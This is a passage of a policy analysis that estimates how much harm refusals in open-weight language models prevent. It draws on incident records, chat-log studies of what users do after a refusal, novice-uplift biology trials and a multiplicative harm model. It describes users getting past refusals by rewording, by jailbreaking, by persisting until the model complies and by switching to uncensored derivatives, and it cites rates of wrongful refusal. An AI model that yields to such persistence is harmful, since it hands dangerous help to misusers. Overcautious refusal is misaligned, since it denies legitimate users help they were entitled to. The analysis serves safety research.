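Records of real attacks could in principle include every kind of model, because cases are selected by the harm involved, whichever tool was used. The largest collection comes from Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit whose benchmark was discussed in an earlier section. According to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, the collection contains over 30 publicly known incidents of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI provided operational help. The incidents involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.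 These totals don't separate hosted chatbots, stock open-weight models and uncensored derivatives, so they don't show what share of incidents involved each type.

Accounts of individual cases often don't name the model either. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists three cases from 2025. In January a person died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas after using generative AI in the planning. Las Vegas police said the tool was ChatGPT, a closed hosted chatbot. In May a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used generative AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for a school stabbing. In June police in New York arrested a suspect for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks, who claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. GNET doesn't name the tool used in the Pirkkala and New York cases.

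A Small Wars Journal review of attacks and plots from 2025 describes more perpetrators turning to "freely available AI products". That phrase could mean the free version of a hosted chatbot, an unmodified model that someone downloaded, or an uncensored derivative. The first seems most likely because hosted chatbots are the easiest to use.

Someone who plans a killing can still be a casual misuser of AI, because even a committed attacker may use whichever chatbot is easiest to access. Cases of serious violence should therefore count as evidence about the second premise, even when the attacker was determined.

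AI companies publish much more detail, but only about their own products. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) describes an Anthropic report on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers seven areas, including cyber operations, influence campaigns, scams and conventional weapons. It includes only cases involving Claude because Anthropic can monitor only its own service. If Claude refused a user who then ran an uncensored model at home, Anthropic would see only that the requests had stopped.

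Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, analysed logs of prompts from attackers' own machines (Biasini, 2026, *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*). The logs came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The analysis covers only AI that runs in the cloud, so an attacker who also ran a local model would appear only as a user of hosted tools.

The logs show that some attackers still use mainstream products with safeguards. The headline of a June article on a Russian security site, *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* ("Hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse"; Antipov, 2026), is therefore hard to accept at face value, though some attackers may well avoid these products.

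This gives the second premise some indirect support. If people with criminal aims often use a well-known product instead of looking for one that never refuses, they might choose open-weight models in the same way and end up with stock versions. But the comparison is weak because leading hosted models are more capable than anything that runs on a laptop and require no installation, so a person may put up with their refusals. Someone who has already decided to run a model at home has given up those advantages, and may have done so to avoid refusals and monitoring.

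### Why none of this gives a share

The table lists the evidence that comes closest to linking misuse to a type of model. The figures cover different kinds of activity, some of it lawful, so they can't be added together.

| Evidence | How researchers found it | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, web applications | Directories of uncensored and sexual chat services | 52 with an uncensored model, 13 without one, 123 unknown |
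| *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, GitHub applications | Names of uncensored models and related terms | Uncensored in all 1,643 |
| UpGuard, servers in sustained use | Scan for servers that displayed requests | Community-made in all 3 |
| Krebs on Security, sex-chat service | Decoy key to a cloud account | Hosted models with safeguards |
| Deutscher Präventionstag, plots and attacks | Public cases | More than 30 cases, not divided by type |
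| GNET, individual attacks | Public cases | 1 closed chatbot, 2 not named |
| Maier, Anthropic's report | Abuse of the company's own service | Claude in every case |
| Biasini, attackers' prompts | Logs from hosted tools | Hosted models only |

No row contains a misuser whom researchers clearly identified as running only a stock open-weight model. Some of the 13 web services without an uncensored model may have run stock models, and so may some of the attackers in Tech Against Terrorism's record. But nobody designed a study to find such people, and the usual methods would miss them.

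Researchers who find people by searching for the names of uncensored models cannot tell from their sample what share of misusers run those models. Suppose 1,000 people misuse open-weight models and 900 of them run stock versions. The search can find only the other 100, so everyone in the sample will be running an uncensored model. If 900 ran uncensored models instead, the share in the sample would still be 100 per cent, even though the true share had risen from 10 to 90 per cent. A larger sample collected in the same way would not help.

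Reports from AI companies have the same problem. Anthropic looks for abuse of its own model, so Claude's share of the abuse it finds will always be 100 per cent. Neither such a report nor a study of uncensored models covers people who run stock open-weight models on their own computers, so combining the two would make it look as though misusers choose only between closed chatbots and uncensored derivatives.

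Those people are also less likely to leave any other trace. No company is watching a stock model on a laptop, and the model's name wouldn't stand out in a search for anything suspicious. If the model refuses, there may be no crime to investigate. So if refusals work, a record of completed attacks would include too few users of stock models, even if most would-be misusers had started with one.

### What range remains

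Among people who try to misuse open-weight models, the relevant figure is the share who run a stock version. People who misuse ChatGPT or Claude don't count, because refusals in released weights don't affect them. No study has measured this share, but two extreme assumptions give a rough idea of where it might lie.

A low estimate is that 20 per cent of people who misuse AI run stock models. This assumes that they resemble the customers of web services that promise no censorship. Of the 65 such services that Lin and colleagues could identify, 13 used no uncensored model. Misusers in general probably run stock models more often than these customers, who deliberately chose a service that promised no censorship. The estimate is crude because it counts services rather than customers, and because some of the 13 may have used only closed models.

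If misusers choose models much as everyone else does, about 95 per cent of them might run stock models, since people download these far more often than uncensored ones. The true figure is probably lower, because misusers have a stronger reason than most people to look for a model that complies.

A stock share of about 20 to 95 per cent is therefore plausible. This range is a judgement based on two imperfect comparisons, not a statistical estimate, and the evidence doesn't strictly rule out values outside it. There is also no reason to prefer the middle of the range. The share probably varies between kinds of misuse. It may be near the bottom of the range for sexual role-play, where specialised models are plentiful and services advertise them openly, and much higher for people who install a popular chatbot for ordinary reasons and later ask it to write a threat.

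## What do people do after a refusal?

Even if most casual misusers run stock models, a refusal prevents harm only if the person refused doesn't get equivalent help elsewhere. In logs of real conversations, people often leave after a refusal, but the logs don't record whether they gave up or went somewhere else. The fourth premise, that most casual misusers who are refused don't find equivalent help, is most plausible for people acting on a single impulse and least plausible for those who repeatedly seek harmful help.

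A refused person can give up, reword the request, switch to an uncensored derivative, try another chatbot, use a search engine or ask another person. Only giving up prevents the harm entirely. An uncensored derivative of the same model is the closest substitute, because it has nearly the same abilities. Another chatbot may refuse too. A search engine can find facts but can't write a threat to a particular neighbour. Another person may object or warn someone.

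### What conversation logs record

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where visitors chose among many models in 2023, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev selected conversations whose opening message received at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation filter, used a language model to label whether each first response was a refusal, and checked whether the user sent another message.

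Thirteen combinations of model and sample had enough data for a precise estimate. In these, the models refused 22,242 opening requests, and users replied in 3,046 of those conversations, or 14 per cent. Of the replies that contained text, 58.3 per cent repeated or reworded the request and 19.5 per cent escalated, for example with a jailbreak or a threat. Another 9.8 per cent changed the subject and 8.1 per cent complained.

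Many people leave after one response whatever it is, so the refusal may not be why the other 86 per cent left. With one version of GPT-4 Turbo, users continued 36 to 41 per cent of the conversations in which the model had answered. A model's responses vary by chance, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation to isolate the effect of refusing. In seven of the 13 combinations, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Among the open-weight chat models, the reduction was 7 points for Vicuna-13b and 12 for Vicuna-33b. The reduction for Koala-13b was smaller and could have been due to chance.

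Kireyev designed this measure to show companies how many users a refusal drives away, so it is not well suited to measuring deterrence. People may leave after an answer because they got what they wanted, and those who leave after a refusal may have given up or tried again in a new conversation.

Many WildChat users evidently tried again after a refusal. The collection includes scrambled internet addresses, which roughly identify repeat users. In the three largest WildChat samples, Kireyev matched refused conversations with answered ones that began with nearly the same prompt, and in 77 to 84 per cent of the pairs both came from the same address. These pairs are a selected group, and the answer may have come before the refusal, so the figure isn't a success rate for retrying. But it does mean that abandoning a conversation is only weak evidence that the user gave up on the request. One prompt,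 for a cartoon story in which a girl hypnotises her cousin, appeared in ten conversations, and the model refused it nine times and answered once. If one person sent all ten, that person got the story, but someone counting abandoned conversations could record nine deterred users.

Some users sent an empty message instead of rewording their request. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, 41 per cent of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model respond again, and in a spot check the model often produced what it had just refused. If all empty messages count as retries, users retried within the same conversation in roughly 11 to 14 per cent of the refused conversations across the 13 combinations. This is a minimum, because it leaves out everyone who tried again in a new conversation or on another service.

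Persistence works much better on some models than on others. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested models as agents under continued pressure after they had refused a request. Llama-3.3-70B went on to give unsafe help after no more than 10 per cent of its initial refusals, compared with 60 per cent for Mistral Large 3. These were constructed tests, and a real casual misuser might stop much sooner.

### Harmful requests and false alarms

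Kireyev's results can't be divided into harmful requests and harmless ones that the models wrongly refused, so they can't be used to estimate how often people with harmful aims give up. The risk threshold was low, so the sample includes the hypnosis story, a request for a violent gangster's speech and one for Python code "to destroy world". Some of the people who kept trying wanted something dangerous, while others wanted fiction or were testing the model.

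There is more evidence about harmless requests. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, after Anthropic had removed those that broke its usage policies. About half contained friction, such as a misunderstanding, a mistake or a refusal. Users took active steps to deal with it in 78.7 per cent of those conversations, and reworded the request in 22.3 per cent. One group of users tried to overcome refusals with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority. But most friction wasn't refusal, so these percentages are mainly evidence that people with an ordinary task keep trying when a chatbot gets something wrong.

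People whose harmless requests are refused can explain what they meant, but they often still get only part of the help they wanted. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested models on conversations in which a harmless request at first looked malicious and the user then clarified it. After the clarification, the models provided between 37.0 and 75.2 per cent of the legitimate help the user wanted. Such users may have a good reason to try another model. Misusers can also offer an innocent explanation, and stating a respectable purpose makes stock models considerably more likely to comply.

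Refusals also affect people in ways that logs don't capture. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian et al., 2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 about refusals in mental health conversations. One user felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot refused to help during an online conflict. Another was angry at being refused but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to recommend seeking help. These accounts suggest that a person's first reaction to a refusal may not last, but they are individual recollections from a small study, and few of the requests were harmful to others.

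### Why the rate of displacement is unknown

No published study appears to have followed refused users from one model to another, and the two main public collections of chat logs are poorly suited to it. On the LMSYS site, a refused visitor could pick another model from a list, but the released data don't identify users, so researchers can't tell who did. Researchers can use WildChat's IP addresses to follow users over time, but only among the OpenAI models on that site. If someone left to install an uncensored derivative of an open-weight model, the log wouldn't show it.

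The people in these collections may also behave differently from casual misusers. Kireyev warns that both sites attracted enthusiasts and testers. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which compared WildChat with Bing Copilot, cautions that findings from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. Enthusiasts probably know more about alternatives, so they may be more likely to switch. But a tester who only wanted to see whether the model would refuse has no reason to switch.

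### Why switching costs less over time

A refusal is much better at stopping a one-off impulse than a repeated activity, because most of the effort of switching to an uncensored derivative comes at the start. The user has to learn that such models exist, find one and install it, but then meets few or no further refusals. A user who instead rewords the refused request may fail, and may have to reword the next one too.

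Refusals can stop a much smaller share of harmful requests from people who make many than from people who make only one, even if both are equally likely to switch models after any given refusal. Suppose that a stock model refuses every harmful request, and that after each refusal a person has a 20 per cent chance of switching to an uncensored derivative, which then answers that request and all later ones. If the person has only one request, the refusal stops it 80 per cent of the time. If they have 50, the expected number that go unanswered is 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁵⁰, or about four, which is 8 per cent of the total.

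The share of people deterred can therefore be much higher than the share of requests prevented. With the same invented numbers, if 90 people each have one harmful request and ten people each have 50, refusals would permanently stop 72 of the 90 one-off users but only about 112 of the 590 requests, or 19 per cent.

The assumption of a constant 20 per cent is crude. People who have stayed with a stock model through several refusals may be especially unlikely to switch, which would make later refusals more effective. Someone might also conclude after one refusal that AI won't help and never ask again, and that refusal would then prevent the whole series. Either would narrow the gap, but only if people with a continuing motive behave this way.

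Whether people switch models after a refusal depends on how long their motive lasts, not on how many crimes they plan. A person who wants to send a threat after an argument may calm down before finding another model. Someone who writes scam messages every day would benefit from switching for months, so it is worth an hour's work. Sexual role-play is also a repeated activity, which may help explain why so many uncensored models and services cater for it. Someone who prepares a single attack over several weeks may ask dozens of questions and also has plenty of time to switch.

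Someone with an impulse to misuse a model will meet a refusal only if they are still running a stock model at the time. Most users have little everyday reason to switch, because stock models rarely refuse ordinary requests. On a sample of 100,000 WildChat prompts, Reflection AI found that Beam refused 2.3 per cent, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 4.3 per cent. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5 per cent of sampled responses in the original LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations and under 1 per cent in the original WildChat conversations. Habit may also keep people on stock models. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that what people use chatbots for changes little over time, although that isn't direct evidence about which model they choose.

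Some people will already have switched to a model that doesn't refuse, perhaps to write violent fiction or because a stock model wrongly refused them. If one of them later wants to threaten somebody, no refusal will make them reconsider. Wrongful refusals can therefore weaken the deterrent by giving harmless users a reason to install a model that some of them later misuse. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

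### Learning from other people

How easily a person can switch also depends on whom they know. Lin and colleagues observed experienced forum users guiding newcomers and sharing scripts with them. People also learn from others how to get round refusals. *WildChat* (2024) reports that many of the jailbreak prompts in its collection were exact copies of ones circulating online.

Word of mouth about uncensored models probably widens the difference between impulsive and repeated misuse. Someone who regularly commits fraud has a reason to spend time on forums where people discuss methods, and may hear about these models there without looking for them. A person who is angry with a former partner for one evening is less likely to be on such a forum.

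### When displacement is only partial

Refusals can reduce harm even if most refused people find help elsewhere, because the alternative may be slower, riskier for them or less useful. For example, if 70 of 100 refused people found a substitute that led to half as much harm as the original model's help would have, refusals would prevent 65 per cent of the harm, even though only 30 people gave up.

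Delaying misuse matters most when the person's motive is short-lived. Someone who switches to a hosted chatbot may be refused again, and they risk detection, which they didn't when running an unmodified model at home. People who turn to a search engine may get less than a model would have given them, as Tech Against Terrorism's pilot suggests.

These advantages mostly disappear when someone installs an uncensored derivative of the model that refused them. The derivative runs just as privately and is about as capable, and installing it delays them only once. The value of a refusal therefore depends on both how many people look for an alternative and which one they choose.

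## What share of the harm comes from unskilled users?

The argument's first premise is that casual misusers account for much of the misuse, but its conclusion is about harm. Unskilled people probably make up most of those who misuse AI. They plausibly cause most of the harm from harassment and fake sexual images, an unknown share of the harm from fraud, and a small share from serious computer intrusion. Nobody has measured their overall share. Bengio and colleagues write that cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and sexual imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

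### How 95 per cent of misusers can cause 10 per cent of the harm

Suppose 1,000 people misuse AI, of whom 950 are unskilled and 50 are skilled. If each unskilled person causes one unit of harm and each skilled person causes 171, the unskilled cause 950 units in total and the skilled cause 8,550. The unskilled are then 95 per cent of the misusers but cause 10 per cent of the harm, so refusals that stopped all of them would still leave 90 per cent of it.

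The table holds the unskilled at 95 per cent of misusers and shows how their share of the harm changes with the gap between them and skilled misusers.

| Harm per skilled person, relative to an unskilled one | Share of harm from unskilled people |
|---|---|
| Equal | 95% |
| 19 times | 50% |
| 171 times | 10% |
| 1,881 times | 1% |

Gaps of this size do occur. In early 2024, scammers used AI to imitate several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call, and the worker sent the scammers $25 million, as much as 25,000 frauds of $1,000 each. Such cases also make the share hard to estimate, because one more fraud of that size in a sample could completely change the result.

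### What incident records count

The $25 million fraud is one of 191 cases that *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gathered from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The study, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, sorted the cases by tactic and goal. In nearly nine out of ten, people used the tools' existing capabilities rather than attacking the tools themselves, and most cases took minimal technical expertise. The most common goal was influencing public opinion (27 per cent), followed by making money from products and services (21 per cent) and fraud (18 per cent).

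This is good evidence that misuse was mostly easy, but it doesn't show that the misusers were mostly unskilled. The collection includes state-sponsored groups and political campaign staff, who used the same simple tools as everyone else. It also counts reports rather than harm, so a fake travel guide on Amazon can count as much as a $25 million fraud. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the press gives less attention to less noticeable harm and may miss covert operations.

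The data are now more than two years old, but later records, such as Tech Against Terrorism's collection and AI companies' threat reports, are narrower. The 2024 collection is therefore still useful for comparing kinds of misuse, but not for judging how common each is today.

### Fraud and phishing

Fraud took little technical skill before AI. Anyone could copy a phishing message, although writing a convincing one in a foreign language took fluency, and tailoring thousands of them took time. A text model removes both obstacles. It doesn't provide victims' contact details, an account to receive the money or a way to move it without being caught, so writing is seldom a beginner's only obstacle.

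Much AI-assisted fraud also depends on voices and faces rather than text. Marchal and colleagues recorded 45 tactics in fraud cases, of which 22 were impersonations of real people. Across all goals, including fraud, 49 of the 56 impersonations involved audio or video, and only three involved text. Refusals by a text model would have made little difference to most of these impersonations.

An amateur fraudster may try once and earn nothing, whereas an organised group can repeat a successful scam every day. Professionals therefore probably take most of the money, even if amateurs send many of the messages. The incident data can't confirm this because they don't divide losses by type of offender.

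### Harassment and sexual imagery

Writing an abusive message takes no skill, and a text model adds little beyond fluency and volume. Making a convincing fake nude used to take skill with photo-editing software, but image models have largely removed that requirement. Of the 16 tactics Marchal and colleagues recorded in harassment cases, 12 were the creation of sexual images, including four involving children. Some cases were bullying campaigns in which people made and shared fake nudes of high-school pupils.

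The harm in such cases is probably spread fairly evenly among offenders, since each typically targets one person or a few. If so, and if most offenders are unskilled, unskilled people cause most of the harm. But people also sell sexual images and "undressing" services. Half of the recorded uses of AI to make sexual images of adults without their consent were for profit. Customers need no skill, but the operator, who may be highly skilled, can supply thousands of them. The unskilled share of the harm then depends on whether the customers or the operator count as its cause.

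Misuse of image tools is an imperfect guide to misuse of text models. An image model is the limiting input for a fake nude, and 22 of the 24 recorded cases of that tactic involved AI-generated still images or video. The picture is itself the harmful product, whereas a scam email or a set of instructions does harm only if someone uses it. People who can't get an image model to make the picture may have no other way of making it, but they can write a threat themselves. Image models also seem to refuse less often than text models, judging by AI Forensics' test of leading image models. The misuse of open image models is therefore strong evidence that unskilled people will use a permissive tool when one is easy to find, but weak evidence of how much harm a text model's refusals prevent.

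Sexual role-play about children, which UpGuard observed on exposed servers, is an exception, because there the text itself is the harmful product.

### Violence by individuals

A person acting alone can kill with a knife or a car, which takes no technical knowledge. Explosives require some, and a text model could help with those or with avoiding the police. But most attacks mainly require intention, a weapon and an opportunity, which a model doesn't supply.

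In Marchal and colleagues' data, terrorism and extremism account for only four of 249 recorded tactics. Three involved fake online personas and one involved mass-producing content. The taxonomy has no category for advice on carrying out an attack, so it was poorly suited to detecting this kind of misuse. Tech Against Terrorism has since collected incidents in which AI gave operational help, and these average about two deaths each.

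Unskilled people may well cause most of the harm in this category, because lethal violence requires little expertise. But for the same reason, many of the attackers could have done as much damage without AI, so refusals would not necessarily have prevented all the deaths linked to these incidents.

### Malware and intrusion

Breaking into a well-defended network has traditionally taken years of training, although beginners could buy ready-made malware. A model can supply the expertise that beginners most lack. Only three of the 249 tactics in the 2024 collection were cyberattacks, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported more evidence of AI use in real attacks, by both criminals and groups associated with states.

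Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI expects most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced actors who use AI to remove bottlenecks and scale up their operations. They also judged that the models of the time struggled to carry out complex operations from start to finish.

That second judgement is out of date. In July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI evaluation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that OpenAI's investigation found the main driver of the break-in was an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. No novice was involved, but the incident shows that a model can now supply much of the skill an attacker once needed.

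Price is not much of an obstacle either. Commey cites estimates by the UK AI Security Institute that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. These figures exclude labour and the work of gaining access to a real target. Skilled attackers probably still cause most of the harm from intrusion, but the unskilled share could grow faster here than in any other category of harm.

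### Biological and chemical weapons

These weapons demand the most skill, including practical laboratory technique that is hard to learn from text, as well as materials and equipment. Past plots also show how unequal harm can be. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, give figures from a database of plots by people and groups outside governments:

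| Weapon | Plots to release an agent | Agent actually used | At least 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 0 |

Fewer than 3 per cent of the chemical plots caused 100 or more casualties. The figures don't measure how skilled the plotters were, but we clearly can't learn much about the total harm by looking at the typical plotter.

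In direct tests, how much AI helped novices depended heavily on whether the task was on a computer or in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often scored higher on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

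Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The participants attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, with no instruction beyond safety training. Four of the 77 with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models seemed to help people get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

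Both studies used models from 2025, and today's are stronger. In a more recent trial, Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific backgrounds five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total. These results show that novices can differ greatly, and that an average over ten people may not describe any of them. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped.

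At Amazon, Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger test of planning, with 527 teams of non-experts. The teams planned a mass-casualty attack or nuclear smuggling. Some used an unreleased model, some used only ordinary internet search, and some worked first without the model and then with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were made with the model. The researchers counted help as material only if it was statistically significant and moved a score by at least a tenth of its range. By that standard, the model helped with radiological plans but not with biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have worked.

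These studies suggest that AI already gives novices much of the knowledge they lack, but that knowledge is only part of what they need. Any severe harm from novices in this category would probably come from a few unusually able or persistent ones.

### The dispute over severe harm

One side of the dispute holds that a few capable actors account for most of the expected severe harm, and that refusals don't affect these actors because they will remove the refusals. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker of this kind, with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They assessed the model with its refusals removed, so the worst-case estimate did not rely on refusals.

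The other side holds that AI matters most where it enables people who could not otherwise do serious damage. Gupta and colleagues worry about people with a little knowledge, such as a single college course in the subject. They leave experts out of their study because experts can already plan attacks, so testing them would not show whom a model newly enables. For most weapons, they also leave out people with no relevant training, because those people could not act on a model's instructions.

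Developers' policies on biological and chemical weapons mostly take this view. Zhang (2026) surveyed 12 companies' policies in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Eight companies described the people they feared in this area, and most of the eight included non-experts. Descriptions of cyber attackers ranged from low-skilled people to well-resourced states. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

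The two sides are partly measuring different things. The first looks at total harm, and the second at the harm that AI adds. In the example of 1,000 misusers, suppose that without AI the 50 skilled people would each have caused 160 units of harm and the 950 unskilled people none. With AI, each skilled person causes 171 units and each unskilled person causes 1. AI therefore adds 550 units of harm from the skilled and 950 from the unskilled, so the unskilled cause 10 per cent of the total harm but 63 per cent of the added harm. If AI had instead doubled the harm from each skilled person, from 85.5 units to 171, the unskilled share of the added harm would be only 18 per cent.

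Which version is closer to the truth probably depends on the kind of harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that experts are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting from AI than entirely new skills. Working faster can let a fraud or hacking group reach more victims, so AI could multiply the harm the group does. Someone building a single weapon may only finish it sooner.

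Commey includes both groups in a mathematical model of release decisions. Sophisticated attackers gain as much from an open-weight model with safeguards as from one without, because they can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards deter some opportunistic misuse. The main scenario assumes 62 per cent deterrence. Commey notes that nobody has measured how many attackers could act only because of easy public access, or how much harm they would do.

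Even if novices matter most, refusals may not stop them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. They were answering test questions rather than announcing an attack, so plainly malicious requests might have been refused more often. But Beam, which refuses most harmful requests, never refused when Reflection AI tested whether it could disguise hazardous DNA sequences from the checks that suppliers run on orders. By contrast, the model in Gupta and colleagues' study no longer gave novices material help with radiological plans after Amazon added safety training and updated its content filters. However, downloaded weights would not include those filters, and the participants could not switch to an uncensored derivative.

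A novice can also be a determined misuser. Making a biological weapon takes months of work, and finding an uncensored derivative would be one of the easiest parts. Someone who gives up at the first refusal would probably have given up at a later obstacle anyway. AI's usefulness to novices is therefore a strong reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models, but much weaker evidence that refusals prevent the worst harms.

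## How much harm could refusals prevent?

The four premises can be combined into a rough estimate. For any one kind of harm, the fraction that refusals prevent is *u* × *s* × *r* × (1 − *d*), where:

- *u* is the share of the harm that casual misusers cause;
- *s* is the share of that casual harm that people first attempt on a stock model;
- *r* is the chance that the stock model withholds useful help, even after the rewording such users try;
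- *d* is the chance that a refused user gets equivalent help elsewhere.

The baseline is the harm that people would do through open-weight models if none of those models refused. It excludes harm done through hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT. All four numbers are weighted by harm, so a fraudster who works every day counts for more than someone who tries once.

Rewording a request on the same model affects *r*, and moving to another source affects *d*. An analyst who counts the same retry under both will underestimate the effect of refusals. People who installed an uncensored derivative before they had a harmful request to make lower *s*, because they never encounter a refusal. If a substitute gives only part of the help, *d* should include only that part.

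### Three illustrative cases

The values in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula behaves. They are not low, central and high estimates.

| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*, harm from casual misusers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *s*, first attempted on a stock model | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| *r*, help withheld | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| *d*, equivalent help found elsewhere | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
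| Fraction of harm prevented | About 30% | About 5% | About 0.3% |

In the favourable case, the product is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.302. About 70 per cent of the harm remains, even though each value is fairly favourable to refusals. Among casual misusers alone, refusals prevent 38 per cent of the harm. Commey, whose model of release decisions is discussed in the previous section, assumes that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse. That would require even more favourable values than these.

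The result cannot exceed the smallest of the four factors (counting 1 − *d* as the fourth). If casual misusers cause a tenth of some harm, refusals can't prevent more than a tenth of it, however good they are. Better refusal training therefore helps much only where the other factors are high. Refusals that never failed would raise the share of harm prevented from 30 to 43 per cent in the favourable case, but only from 0.3 to 0.9 per cent in the unfavourable case.

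The favourable result is about 112 times the unfavourable one. Displacement contributes most to that gap, a factor of six, while each of the other inputs contributes a factor of two to three. Errors in *d* matter most when *d* is high. If the true value in the unfavourable case were 0.8 rather than 0.9, refusals would prevent twice as much harm.

### Which values the evidence constrains

The evidence is strongest for *r*. Tests of stock models suggest that it is about 0.4 to 0.9 for ordinary crime, depending on the model and the wording of the request. The favourable value of 0.7 is realistic for a strict model but not for a permissive one. Values are probably lower for technical subjects, where most novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had little difficulty getting sensitive information.

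A plausible range for *s* is 0.2 to 0.95, but it comes from rough comparisons with web services and download counts. It also isn't weighted by how much harm each person does. Weighting would probably lower it, because people who misuse models repeatedly have the most reason to switch. Better data will be hard to get because, as NPR points out, developers can't monitor what people ask a model they run on their own computers.

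The other two values, *u* and *d*, are guesses, since nobody has measured either.

A company that hosts open-weight models could learn a little more by applying Kireyev's method to its own users. The method needs only a log and costs about 30 US cents per 1,000 conversations. In one of the deployments Kireyev studied, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, apparently because persistent users kept retrying. Results like that would help to estimate how much rewording *r* has to withstand, but would not help to estimate *d*.

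Multiplying the ranges for *s* and *r* gives 0.08 to 0.86, so stock models may withhold help with 8 to 86 per cent of the harm that casual misusers attempt. Estimating how much harm this prevents still requires guessing *u* and *d*. For everyday crime, the evidence doesn't rule out either the favourable or the middle case, and we can't tell from it which is closer to the truth.

### Why the factors move together

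Anything that makes uncensored derivatives easier to find leads more people to start with them and also makes them easier to switch to after a refusal, so it lowers *s* and raises *d* together. A calculation that changes only one of these factors therefore misses part of the effect.

In the favourable case, if easier access lowered *s* from 0.9 to 0.6, the share of harm prevented would fall from 30 to 20 per cent. If *d* also rose from 0.4 to 0.7, the share would fall to 10 per cent, a third of its original level, even though the stock model would refuse just as often.

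Uploads of original uncensored models nearly quadrupled after late 2025, but ease of installation may matter more than the number of models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that in mid-2024 people created about 30 applications a month that used or recommended such models, and by late 2025 they created 140 to 188 a month. The increase began before the surge in uploads, at about the time the models became easier to install. That timing doesn't show that easier installation caused the increase, and the finding concerns programmers rather than casual misusers. If casual misusers respond to convenience in the same way, though, refusals may be losing effect faster than upload counts suggest.

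Stricter training raises *r*, but if wrongful refusals drive people to uncensored derivatives, it also lowers *s*, which cancels part of the benefit.

Differences between people have the opposite effect on the estimate. Suppose that half of the casual harm comes from people who know about uncensored derivatives and half from people who don't. The informed group first attempts 30 per cent of its harm on stock models, and 90 per cent of those refused find a substitute. For the uninformed group, the figures are 90 and 30 per cent. Both *s* and *d* average 60 per cent, which gives an estimate of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Calculating each group separately gives 0.03 and 0.63, which average 0.33.

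The simple averages understate the effect of refusals because most people who would switch to an uncensored model have already done so. The people who still get refused are mainly those a refusal can stop. A survey asking all misusers whether they could find an uncensored model would therefore overestimate *d*, which should be measured only among people a stock model has refused.

### A frequent, mild harm and a rare, severe one

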